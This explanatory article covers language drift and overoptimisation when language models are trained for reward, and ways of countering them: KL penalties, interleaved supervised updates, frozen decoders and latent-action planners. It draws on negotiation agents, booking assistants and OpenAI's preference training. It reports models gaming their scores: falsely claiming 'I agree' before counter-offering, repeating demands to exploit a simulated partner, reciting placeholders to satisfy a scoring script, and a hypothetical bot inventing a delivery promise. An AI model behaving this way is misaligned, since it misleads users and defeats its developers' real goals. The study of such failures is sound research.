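# Optimising a language model's text for a fixed goal without losing fluency: KL penalties, frozen models and learned planners

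## Why maximising a score can ruin a model's language

A language model learns to write by predicting text that people have written. Developers often train it a second time to maximise a score, such as its points in a game, another model's rating of its replies, or the share of maths problems it gets right. This usually raises the score, but it can also ruin the model's writing, a problem commonly called language drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a slow loss of a language's grammar and meaning in agents trained only to complete a task. Researchers saw it in negotiation agents in 2017, and *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes it as a growing problem in the written reasoning of the most capable current models.

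### From predicting words to maximising a reward

A language model takes the words so far and gives a probability to every possible next word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "all", the word "the" has probability 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Models actually use tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a thousand-token reply is calculated the same way.

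Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, the prompt is the situation, the whole reply is the action, and the *reward* is one number for the finished reply. The training program samples replies, scores them and changes the model's weights in proportion to the average of

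(R − b) × Σ ∇ log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Here R is the reward for the reply, b is a baseline such as the average reward in the batch, and π is the policy. Each ∇ term is the direction of weight change that makes one token more probable. The update therefore makes every token in a reply more probable if the reply's reward is above the baseline, and less probable if it is below.

That formula accounts for readability only if R depends on it. Suppose a model solves a sum correctly but writes "lantern" halfway through its working. The update raises the probability of "lantern" along with that of the correct steps. If a word has no bearing on the score, updates over many samples raise and lower its probability by about the same amount, so it drifts randomly. If an odd word tends to accompany high scores, its probability rises steadily. Some algorithms estimate a separate value for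 each token, but they learn those values from the same rewards.

Sullivan and Koller prove a version of this for models that reason in writing and are rewarded only for a correct final answer. Such training can move the model arbitrarily far from human language without ever lowering the expected reward. Supervised training, in which the model learns to predict a fixed set of texts, cannot do this because the model has to keep some probability on every text in the set. The proof shows only that unlimited drift is possible, and the bound on drift under supervised training, though finite, may be enormous. Their measure of drift also grows when a model merely stops using phrasings that people use, so a large value does not necessarily mean the text is gibberish.

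An older experiment makes the damage easy to measure. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) chained two small translation models together, one from French to English and one from English to German. They rewarded the first model only for how well the second could recover the correct German. On BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a human translation, the German rose from 16.30 to 24.51 while the English in the middle fell from 27.18 to 12.38. The first model also tended to repeat the same token, because stopping earned no extra reward, until the researchers capped the length of its messages.

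### Three kinds of bad text

Suppose a bicycle shop trains a model to answer customers and rewards it based on a classifier's estimate of how satisfied each customer will be.

Maximising the classifier's score can produce text like "glad glad bike refund-yes glad thank". The classifier learned from readable messages, so its scores for nonsense are largely arbitrary, and some nonsense will score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a real example, in which models repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model favours them. Output that is unreadable, ungrammatical or endlessly repetitive is called degenerate text.

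A model trained to maximise a score might open every message, whatever the question, with "Great question! Your happiness is our top priority." Each message is good English, so the fault only shows when someone reads many of them. Early chat models overused "Certainly!" and "As an AI language model" in the same way. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that even a perfect reward has this problem. If a single text has the highest reward, the policy with the highest expected reward produces that text every time, because giving any probability to another text lowers the average.

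They concede that for some tasks, such as translating a sentence, one might care only about the single best output, but reply that the full spread of probabilities is still useful, for instance as a measure of how uncertain the model is.

The third case is harder to catch. A customer asks where her bicycle is, and the model replies, "It left our warehouse this morning and will reach you by noon tomorrow," though nobody has packed it. The classifier rates the message highly because it is fluent and specific, and customers like such messages. A high *proxy reward*, the score that training maximises, no longer shows that the model has met the *true goal*, what the shop wanted the score to measure. *Overoptimisation* means pushing the proxy so far that results on the true goal get worse. In chat models, it often produces flattery or long, confident answers that help no more than short ones.

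Checking for fluency doesn't stop a model's text from losing its intended meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that should convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". It might send "floopy globber" if it has no constraint, or "democracy is a political system" if it is constrained only to be fluent.

### Perplexity and KL divergence

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A perplexity of 4 means the model predicted the text as well, on average, as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. For "all the" in the earlier example, the perplexity is 1/√(0.44 × 0.77), or about 1.7.

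Researchers can measure the trained model's perplexity on human text, where a rise means the model has become less human-like, or the original model's perplexity on the trained model's output. Both measures can miss problems. Endless repetition can have low perplexity, because after ten copies of a phrase the eleventh is easy to predict, and the false promise about the bicycle looks like normal text.

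KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) compares two probability distributions directly:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

It is zero when the two are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose the *reference model*, usually a copy of the model from before the reward training, gives two possible replies probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the trained policy gives each 0.5. Then

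D(policy ‖ reference) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51 nats

A real model has too many possible replies to sum over them all, so training programs sample replies from the policy and average the difference between the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to them.

Swapping the two distributions gives a different number, about 0.37 nats. D(policy ‖ reference), the *reverse* KL, averages over what the policy writes, while D(reference ‖ policy), the *forward* KL, averages over what the reference writes. If the policy always gives the common reply, the reverse KL is only ln(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats, but the forward KL is infinite because the policy never gives a reply that the reference gives one time in ten. *TMPO* (2026) states the general rule that dropping an option altogether adds an infinite penalty to the forward KL and none to the reverse.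 If the policy instead always produces a garbled string that the reference would write once in a million replies, the reverse KL rises to ln(1,000,000), about 13.8 nats.

Reverse KL is therefore good at detecting gibberish but rather poor at detecting overused patterns. If the reference model opens one reply in five with "Certainly!", a policy that always does so, and otherwise writes like the reference, has a reverse KL of only ln 5, or about 1.6 nats.

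Most KL penalties in language-model training use reverse KL, but papers disagree about whether they should. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for a small model on maths problems, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more random than maths requires. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that forward KL worked better, improving results for both single and repeated attempts. Models trained with reverse KL, or with no KL term, became less likely to find a right answer in several attempts and lost earlier knowledge.

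### Four kinds of constraint

The most common remedy is to subtract a penalty for distance, so that training maximises

expected reward − β × D(policy ‖ reference)

The weight β (beta) sets how much distance from the reference counts against reward, so a larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference. Korbak and colleagues point out that the penalty amounts to giving each text a new reward, equal to r + β(log π_ref − log π). The first logarithm favours text that is probable under the reference, and the second counts against text the policy already produces too often. The best possible policy is then the reference with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward text. However, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves variety but sacrifices some training accuracy, and that it can hold back learning when the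 original model is weak.

Another approach continues ordinary language training alongside the reward training, either by alternating between the two or by combining them, so that the model must keep predicting human text while it learns to score. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by adding a term for the probability of documents from the original training corpus. The effect resembles that of forward KL. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such training forces the model to keep some probability on everything in the data. It has less influence on what the model writes in situations the data does not cover. The choice of texts also matters a good deal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an experiment in which supervised training on a street-navigation task cut accuracy from 80.8% to 1.3% once the instructions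 switched from compass directions to left and right. Reinforcement learning on the same task raised it to 91.8%.

Trainers can also limit which parts of the system learn. A *frozen backbone* is a language model whose weights stay fixed while another component trains around it. That component might be a *planner*, which learns from the reward what to say and leaves the wording to the language model. This training can't damage the frozen model's English, but the model can still write badly if the planner gives it inputs unlike those it was trained on. The risk is small if the planner passes it a plain English instruction, and larger if it passes a string of learned numbers.

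The strictest option is to choose only among outputs that the original model proposes. The simplest version, *best-of-n*, samples n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) used a learned version for a game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick it out. A frozen captioning model proposed 20 captions, and a small trained component chose one. The paper describes this as separating "what" to say from "how" to say it. With human listeners, the method beat the alternatives tested, which included a KL penalty and mixed training.

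Selection alone can help a lot. In a test with human players on the harder pairs of pictures, listeners were right 81% of the time when the speaker passed on a random human-written caption of the target, and 97% when the speaker could choose the caption that best told the pictures apart. But selection can only choose from the replies the model samples, and if a winning reply has a probability of one in a thousand, 20 samples will include it only about 2% of the time. Best-of-n selection will also pick a fluent lie if the scoring rule favours it.

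### What a constraint costs

These methods differ in how much of the goal they give up and which kind of bad text they prevent. Sullivan and Koller argue that some loss of reward is unavoidable, because they prove that loosening any cap on drift from human language raises the maximum reward. They have not yet tested this experimentally, and part of the effect is true almost by definition. People get hard problems wrong, so a model that gets them right has moved away from the human distribution even if its prose has not changed. They reply that if a model wrote human-style faulty working and then gave correct answers, the words in the working would no longer mean what they used to. They leave open how steep the trade-off is in practice and suggest that it depends on the task.

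The translation experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how far practice can depart from the worst case.

| What the researchers did | English BLEU | German BLEU (the goal) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Froze the English writer, trained the German translator | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Trained both on the German score alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Added a reward for probable English | 25.05 | 27.66 |
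| Added rewards for probable English and for matching a picture | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Freezing the model that writes English kept about three quarters of the gain in the German score. Training it too raised the German score by roughly two more points but lowered the English score by nearly fifteen. Adding a reward for probable English restored most of that loss and raised the German score further. The models were tiny by present standards, and the two bottom rows use a fluency model trained on image captions, the same kind of text as the task. With a fluency model trained on Wikipedia articles instead, the reward raised the English score only to 21.63.

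## Negotiation agents that drifted, and the planners that kept them readable

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers at Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University trained neural networks to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. The networks were much smaller than those behind today's chat agents, but three papers used the same game, so they allow a fairly direct comparison of two ways to keep a model's language readable. One mixes ordinary language training into the reward training. The other lets the reward change what the model decides to say but not how it words it.

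### The bargaining game

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game. Two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls, and each privately learns how much each type of object is worth to them. The objects' total value is always 10 points for each player. The players exchange messages until one declares a deal, and then each separately enters who gets what. Both score zero if their entries conflict or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

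Because the players value the items differently, a good deal can leave both well off. In one game, a person and a trained agent divided a book, a hat and three balls. The person valued the book at 3 points, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The agent valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at nothing. The agent took the book and the hat for 10 points, and the person took the balls for 6.

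The researchers paid online workers to play against each other and collected 5,808 dialogues. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words, or roughly 290,000 words in all. The researchers then trained a recurrent network to predict these dialogues. Such a network reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary as a list of numbers. The part that wrote the messages had a summary of just 128 numbers and was trained on no other English. It wrote fluently but bargained badly, because it compromised too readily.

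### Reward training with a fixed partner

To make the model bargain harder, the researchers had it play against a copy of itself and rewarded it with the points it won. After each game, the training program adjusted the probability of every word the learner had written, with a weight of

0.95^(steps from the word to the end of the dialogue) × (points won − running average)

The last words therefore counted most. A word 50 steps from the end had about 8% of the weight of the final one.

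The researchers updated only one of the two copies during this training. When they updated both, the models diverged from human language, probably because two learners can settle on any code that works between them and their score doesn't depend on whether anyone else can read it. A fixed partner trained only on human messages responds sensibly only to something like English, so the learning copy has to stay close to English to score well.

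As a further safeguard, the program made one ordinary language-training update on a batch of 16 human examples after every four reward updates. These *interleaved supervised updates* had a learning rate (the size of each step) five times that of the reward updates, so each one could move the model considerably back towards human text.

Against the fixed partner, the average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 points. By the paper's measures, the language hardly got worse. Perplexity on unseen human dialogues rose from 5.47 to 5.86, about 7%. The researchers also had each model rank the message a person actually sent among 2,083 human messages, and the reward-trained model did very slightly better than the original. Lewis and colleagues point out that higher perplexity need not mean worse English. A model that has learned to make offers unlike people's will also assign lower probability to the offers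 people make.

The paper also tested a look-ahead method called dialogue rollouts. The model writes ten candidate messages, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the candidate with the best average result. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so it is a form of selection. The last three columns of the table below show how each agent did in negotiations with people.

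| Agent | Score against fixed partner | Score with people, failed deals counted as 0 | Score with people, completed deals only | Deals completed with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 67.3% |
| Look-ahead | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 72.1% |
| Reward training and look-ahead | 8.3 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 57.2% |

Agents trained by reinforcement learning did better than imitation-trained agents in negotiations with people, as stated in the paper's introduction, but only in the deals that went through. With failed deals included, reward training lowered the agent's score from 4.7 to 4.3 and that of the people it played against from 5.8 to 5.0. Look-ahead without reward training was the only method that raised the overall score.

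The agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The fixed partner was inclined to give in, but people often preferred zero points to surrendering to a stubborn opponent. Some agents also opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. The researchers suspect this worked in simulation because messages that start that way usually come at the end of a human dialogue, so the partner model predicted no further haggling.

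This was overoptimisation, although the scoring rule itself was exact. The partner was an imperfect proxy for people because it conceded where they would not. Neither the fixed partner nor the interleaved updates could prevent this, because the stubborn messages were all acceptable English.

### The secret-language headlines

The discarded run, in which both copies learned, became far better known than the results. The *Telegraph* reported that Facebook had shut down robots after they invented their own language, and many reports suggested that the researchers had shut them down out of fear.

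Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, corrects this account after interviewing Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper. The researchers changed the training set-up because they wanted agents that could bargain with people, and a private shorthand was no use for that. They then continued the research. Facebook's June 2017 announcement mentions the drift while describing the training method, as the reason for keeping the partner fixed.

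Kahn gives "i i can i i i everything else" as an example of the drifted text and reads it as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. He describes such messages as an efficient shorthand, but the 2017 paper doesn't establish that. It reports the drift without measuring it, and some of the repetition may have meant nothing, since words that don't affect the score can drift too.

Batra told Kahn that people like to see intention in things with "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations". Here, the explanation is that the agents were rewarded for points and not for using English.

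### Codes for what a message does

The same weights control what a model offers and how it phrases the offer, so reward updates keep disturbing its language even as interleaved updates repair it. Yarats and Lewis, who had both worked on the 2017 paper, gave these two jobs to separate networks in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (2018). A plan selector picks one of 50 codes, and a writer network turns the code into a message.

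It is difficult to make the codes stand for plans. Earlier systems learned codes that helped to predict the words of the message, which tends to group messages that look alike. "I'll take one hat" and "I'll take two hats" share nearly all their words but are different offers. Yarats and Lewis instead chose codes by how well they predicted what happened next.

During this stage, an encoder replaces each message in a human dialogue with a code. A predictor uses only the codes so far to predict the next message and the deal the players are heading for. For each message, the program tries all 50 codes and keeps the one that leads to the best predictions, also taking into account the probability the encoder assigned it. It then adjusts both networks towards that choice. A code is useful only if it captures something that affects the rest of the conversation, such as who wants the hat.

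Human dialogues show the deal only at the end, so after each message a separate classifier estimates what the players would agree to if they stopped there. The predictor learns to match this estimate.

The writer and the plan selector then learn from the finished codes. The writer receives a code and the conversation so far, but not what the objects are worth to the agent, so it depends on the code for what to propose. The selector, which does receive those values, learns to predict which code fits a person's next message, because the message's effect can't be observed in advance in a live game.

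The codes captured meaning to some degree. With two books, a hat and two balls to divide, one code produced both "i want the hat" and "i need the hat . you can have all the books and the balls", which propose the same split. A comparison model without the encoder's pre-training assigned the same code to "i can not make that deal . i need the hat and one book" and "i can give you the hat and 1 ball", which are nearly opposite offers.

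Even before any reward training, the plan model also negotiated better than the word-by-word model. It scored 6.75 points against a word-by-word opponent, while a second copy of that opponent scored 5.33. Its perplexity on human dialogues was slightly lower, at 5.24 compared with 5.47. Of its distinct messages, 60% did not appear in the training data, compared with 18% for a model with no codes. It contradicted itself within a message more often, but only in about 1% of its messages.

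### Training only the plan selector

Yarats and Lewis compared three kinds of reward training. The first changed all the weights, the second did the same but interleaved supervised updates, and the third changed only the plan selector. They tried many settings and plotted the best reward each method could reach without exceeding a given perplexity. Training all the weights could reach high rewards, but only with poor language. Training only the selector raised the reward while perplexity stayed close to its starting level.

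They then ran 1,415 dialogues on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, pairing people at random with a model or another person. Afterwards the people rated their partner's language from 1 to 5.

| Player | Score with people | Language rating |
|---|---|---|
| Word-by-word model, imitation only | 5.30 | 3.56 |
| Word-by-word model, reward training | 6.01 | 3.52 |
| Word-by-word model, look-ahead | 6.99 | 3.43 |
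| Plan model, imitation only | 5.42 | 3.68 |
| Plan model, reward training | 6.26 | 3.60 |
| Plan model, look-ahead | 7.45 | 3.55 |
| Person | 6.64 | 3.85 |

The plan model beat the word-by-word model on both measures in every pairing. However, it already led in language before the reward training, and freezing the writer did not visibly protect that lead. Reward training lowered the plan model's language rating by 0.08 and the word-by-word model's by 0.04. The paper gives no margins of error for these ratings, so differences this small may well be noise. It also doesn't report how often the agents reached agreement with people, so we can't tell whether people still walked away from the reward-trained agents.

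The methods differed more clearly in repetition. The same message appeared more than once in 12% of dialogues after reward training on all the weights with interleaved updates, and in 1% after reward training on the selector alone.

That comparison counts only exact repeats. The writer is conditioned on the conversation so far and was trained on dialogue between people, who seldom send the same sentence twice. If the selector chose the same plan every turn, the writer would probably word it differently each time. The 1% figure is therefore good evidence that the text stayed varied, but weaker evidence that the agent had stopped making the same demand. After reward training, games between people and the plan model averaged 6.5 turns instead of 3.1, which would fit with harder bargaining.

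### Latent actions and the shorter horizon

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) developed the same division of labour into a general method, *latent action reinforcement learning* (LaRL), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*. A latent action is a learned code that a planner chooses and a decoder turns into text. Reward training changes the planner but not the decoder.

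Ordinary reward training treats every word as a decision. If cₜ is the conversation before turn t and wₜⱼ is the j-th word of the reply, the direction in which the program changes the weights is

∇J = E[ Σₜ Σⱼ Rₜⱼ ∇ log p(wₜⱼ | earlier words, cₜ) ]

J is the expected reward, E means an average over sampled dialogues, and R is the later reward minus a baseline. LaRL treats each turn's code zₜ as the decision instead:

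∇J = E[ Σₜ Rₜ ∇ log p(zₜ | cₜ) ]

The inner sum over words is gone, so a dialogue of T turns with U words each involves T decisions at the code level, compared with T × U at the word level. Turns in the bargaining game average about eight words, so choosing one code replaces about eight word choices.

It is easier to work out which decisions led to the reward when there are fewer of them. Word-level training needs many games to average out the effect of irrelevant words, and it also changes how the network phrases things. Code-level training assigns credit to the whole offer and leaves the decoder's weights unchanged.

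A LaRL code can take far more values than a number from 1 to 50. It consists of ten symbols with 20 possible values each, which allows 20¹⁰ combinations, or about ten trillion. The planner chooses the ten symbols independently, so it assigns only 200 probabilities per turn.

### The best reward within a perplexity limit

To compare reward and language together, Zhao and colleagues drew a *language-constrained reward curve*, much like the plot in Yarats and Lewis. They saved each model repeatedly during training and recorded the reward Rᵢ and the perplexity on human text pᵢ of each saved version i. The height of the curve at a perplexity limit x is

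max Rᵢ over all i with pᵢ < x

When reward is plotted against perplexity, a good method's curve rises steeply at low perplexity. If the curve rises only at higher perplexity, the method is gaining reward by making its text less fluent.

Zhao and colleagues compared LaRL with a word-level model on the bargaining game. The word-level model followed the 2017 recipe of one supervised update for every four reward updates, while LaRL used no supervised updates during reward training. Both played against the same simulated partner, trained on the human dialogues.

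| Agent | Perplexity | Reward | Deals completed | Distinct replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, before reward training | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Word-level, after | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| LaRL, before reward training | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| LaRL, after | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The word-level model finished with a slightly higher reward, but it used only five different replies across all the test games. It had learned to exploit a weakness in the simulated partner, which gave way if the agent kept insisting on the hat and the ball. In one sample game, the agent sends "I need the hat and ball" three times. The partner objects twice, once replying that it needs the hat, and then accepts, giving the agent a score of 10.

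At a perplexity limit of 7, the curve includes the final LaRL model, which scores 7.27 points. It excludes the final word-level model, leaving only earlier versions of that model with lower rewards.

The word-level result also shows that the four-to-one ratio alone doesn't determine how much supervised training is safe. With that ratio, Lewis and colleagues ended at a perplexity of 5.86 and Zhao and colleagues ended at 8.23. Their networks and other training settings also differed.

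A rise in perplexity can also have different causes in each method. LaRL's decoder didn't change, so the rise in perplexity from 5.35 to 6.14 must come from the planner, which now chooses codes that fit human replies less well. That may reflect a change of tactics with no loss of grammar. In a word-level model, changed tactics and damaged grammar both raise perplexity, so perplexity alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

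Zhao and colleagues did not test their agents with people. LaRL's varied replies suggest that it relied less on a single trick, and they report that it asked about preferences and requested different offers as well as insisting on key objects. But in both of their sample games, it wins by rewording the same demand until the partner agrees. Given the 2017 experience, a score won this way against a simulator may not carry over to people.

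### A booking assistant that recited placeholders

The second test used MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 human dialogues in which an assistant finds and books things such as trains and restaurants. The test had no simulated user. The model wrote a reply for each of the assistant's turns in a human dialogue, but the original conversation stayed unchanged, so the user's next turn always responded to the human assistant, however garbled the model's reply was.

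A script then scored the replies. Its *success rate* is the share of dialogues in which the assistant makes a suitable recommendation and supplies everything the user asked for. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (2021) explains that the standard MultiWOZ scores apply to text in which placeholders replace details such as venue names. The placeholders stop an error in a name from affecting the score, but they also prevent people from holding live conversations with the system.

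Before reward training, the word-level model succeeded in 61.0% of dialogues and LaRL in 57.4%. Afterwards, their success rates were 79.1% and 79.2%, close to the 82.3% for the human assistants. But the word-level model's language deteriorated much more. Its perplexity rose from 3.98 to 17.11, compared with a rise from 4.05 to 5.22 for LaRL, and its BLEU score for overlap with the human replies fell from 18.9 to 1.4.

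In one conversation about trains, the word-level model's reply began "TRAIN is leaving PLACE on DAY on DAY on TRAIN" (capitals mark placeholders). The script checked for the requested kinds of information, so listing placeholders was a good way to satisfy it. LaRL offered a train with its departure and arrival details in an ordinary sentence and asked whether to book it. Its decoder had only learned to put placeholders into sentences, so the planner could not produce a bare list of them.

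LaRL's BLEU score still fell from 19.1 to 12.8 when it was trained for reward. Some of that drop may have come from giving more information than the human assistant had given. The success rate is also weak evidence that real users would have got their tickets, because the script that measures it can't distinguish a helpful reply from a string of placeholders.

The word-level model in this comparison was trained without supervised updates because that version earned the highest reward. When Zhao and colleagues added one supervised update per hundred reward updates, the replies became much more readable, but the success rate stopped rising sooner. LaRL avoided most of this trade-off between readability and success.

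### Codes the decoder never saw

A decoder learns what to write for the codes used in training. Given any other code, it still produces text, but it hasn't been trained on what that text should be. This is the main weakness of a planner that uses learned codes, and it can appear before any reward training begins.

The usual way to learn codes is to have a helper network read the human reply and pick a code to describe it, and to train the decoder on those codes. In a live conversation there is no human reply to read, so the planner has to pick a code from the conversation alone, and its choices may differ from those the decoder was trained on. When Zhao and colleagues trained their basic models this way for the bargaining game, perplexity was about 80 with symbol codes and about 110,000 with codes made of continuous numbers.

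They fixed this by dropping the helper and training the decoder on the planner's own codes. Perplexity fell to 5.35 for both types. They also added a small KL penalty that kept the planner's choices spread out. Without it, the planner settled on a few codes so early that reward training had little to explore, and the best reward with symbol codes was 4.23 instead of 7.27.

Reward training with continuous codes, which were lists of 200 numbers, was unstable and often broke the model. During language training, the KL penalty kept most of the numbers fairly close to zero, but the reward updates had no such term. If larger values of one number went with good deals, each update could push that number higher, with no upper limit. Eventually the planner would send the decoder a code far from any in its training, and the reply could be anything. Those replies would then determine the next rewards,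 so the planner would be learning from noise.

Zhao and colleagues suspect this but did not test it directly. It fits their results, in which the best reward was 6.67 with continuous codes and 7.27 with symbols.

Symbols can't drift in this way. The planner can only pick one of 20 values for each symbol, however strongly the reward favours a choice, and the decoder saw all of those values in training. But it will never have seen most combinations of them, because ten trillion are possible and it trained on fewer than 6,000 dialogues. The 50 codes in Yarats and Lewis are safer in this respect but can express much less. The same problem arises in later work that attaches planners to large frozen chat models or trains latent actions inside large models.

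### What small networks can show about present models

These networks learned English from about 290,000 words of negotiation dialogue. A present-day language model is pretrained on far more text, so the 2017 results are a poor guide to how quickly it would drift from fluent English.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to the negotiation game with books, hats and balls, using GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. In each of up to ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers trained it on the dialogues with above-average scores. The main experiments used no human games, no interleaved updates and no fixed partner. Both sides changed together, the arrangement that had ruined the language in 2017.

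This time the text stayed readable enough for people to bargain with the model, and its average score against them rose from 0.8 to 4.9. The share of messages that GPT-4 flagged as containing false or impossible statements fell from 27% to 6%. The dialogues became shorter and their vocabulary smaller. When the researchers instead rewarded both players for their combined points, the dialogues grew longer and the vocabulary did not shrink.

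Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for drift to set in, or that better language models resist it. They also suggest that a model trained on many people's writing behaves more like a varied population than a single partner. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. The training method was different too, since the model learned only by imitating its own better games, and training never pushed down the probability of a bad message.

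Training also put less pressure on the language than one would expect from the scores. GPT-3.5 began by breaking the rules and inventing objects, and it reached a deal with people in only 13.3% of games. After training, that rate rose to 76.5%, which accounts for nearly all the improvement. Among completed deals with people, scores did not rise over the rounds. Training on 300 human games, with no self-play, brought the model to 4.8 points. So most of the available reward came from following the rules and making consistent offers, which needs clear English. The agents of 2017 could already do both, so their extra points had to come from something else.

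Harder reward training brings the old failures back. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model to sell to frozen buyer models from OpenAI, with a KL penalty in every run. Each pair negotiated contracts with seven to ten terms, and a formula scored the result for the seller. They then tested the sellers on two buyers held out of training: GPT-5.6-Terra, from the same family as the training buyers, and Claude Sonnet 5, from Anthropic.

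The smallest model, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, went wrong when trained at ten times the study's standard learning rate. More than half its messages began with "I appreciate", up from 16% before training, and 92% contained stray fragments of computer code. When a negotiation failed, the seller had typically repeated the same refusal in all twelve of its turns. The model's average score still rose because, like the agents of 2017, it had learned what a particular kind of partner would accept. The whole gain came from negotiations with GPT-5.6-Terra, and the model did no better against Claude Sonnet 5 than before training.

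The same model trained at three times the standard learning rate scored about as well overall and showed none of these faults, so small size alone did not cause them. Tabacof and Joglekar ran each setting only once and tested on only two buyers, so the learning rate at which the faults begin is uncertain.

The KL divergence from the original model did not indicate which seller had broken down. It was 0.313 for the seller that broke down, lower than the 0.437 for a 31-billion-parameter seller that passed all four checks planned in advance, although 30% of the latter's messages began with the same three words.

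## OpenAI's early preference training and the KL penalty

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI trained language models to write text that people preferred. To keep the text readable, they used a KL penalty, which became a standard part of training on human preferences. The penalty lowers the reward for gibberish but doesn't rule it out, and it does little to stop fluent text that serves the wrong goal.

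### Melodies and molecules

The penalty came to language models from work on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a small network that had learned to predict the next note in 30,000 songs. Its melodies were dull, and 63% of its notes were in passages that repeated one note excessively. They then trained it again, giving it points for following rules of melody, such as staying in key, and deducting 100 points each time it repeated a note too often.

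They knew the rules were an incomplete account of good music, so they wanted the network to retain what it had learned from real songs. They kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalised the new one for KL divergence from it. Excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners rated the new melodies as more pleasing than the old ones. The researchers also trained a network on the rules alone. It drifted until the original network gave its notes a typical probability of about 0.026, the same as an even spread over the 38 options at each step.

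A second experiment, on molecules written as strings of letters, was less successful. The score combined several properties of useful drugs, and the network could raise it by writing "N" over and over or one long chain of carbon atoms. The researchers had to add separate penalties for very short strings and long carbon chains. The network still favoured simple molecules with a lot of carbon. Carbon is common in real molecules, so the original network already gave it a high probability and the KL penalty on it was small.

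### A penalty on every token

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters. Paid labellers saw four possible continuations of a passage, or four summaries of an article, and picked the best. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The researchers then trained GPT-2 to maximise

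R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, r is the reward model's score, π is the policy and ρ is the reference model. The second term, averaged over replies sampled from the policy, is β times the reverse KL divergence.

Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy's replies varied and similar to the text the reward model was trained on. In two of their four tasks, the penalty was also part of the goal. Labellers chose the happiest or most vividly descriptive continuation of a story, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the story coherent and on topic.

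The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

ln( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) = Σ ln( π(token | x and earlier tokens) / ρ(token | x and earlier tokens) )

The training program can therefore apply the KL penalty to each token as the policy writes it and add the reward model's score at the end. In the earlier example, a model writes "lantern" in the middle of a correct calculation. If the policy gives the word a probability of one in a hundred there and the reference gives it one in a million, the program deducts β ln 10,000, or about 9.2β. The deduction also counts against the tokens before "lantern", because they led up to it, but not against the tokens after it.

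To test the effect of removing the KL penalty, the researchers trained GPT-2 without it to maximise the score from a classifier trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews. The model continued every story with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive.

They also tried rewarding randomness alone, but the model still produced gibberish, though it was slightly more varied. The KL penalty also rewards randomness, so it must keep the text readable by favouring text that has a high probability under the reference model.

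### Adjusting beta during training

Two training runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target distance and let the program adjust β to reach it. At each step, the program calculated

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

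new β = old β × (1 + 0.1e)

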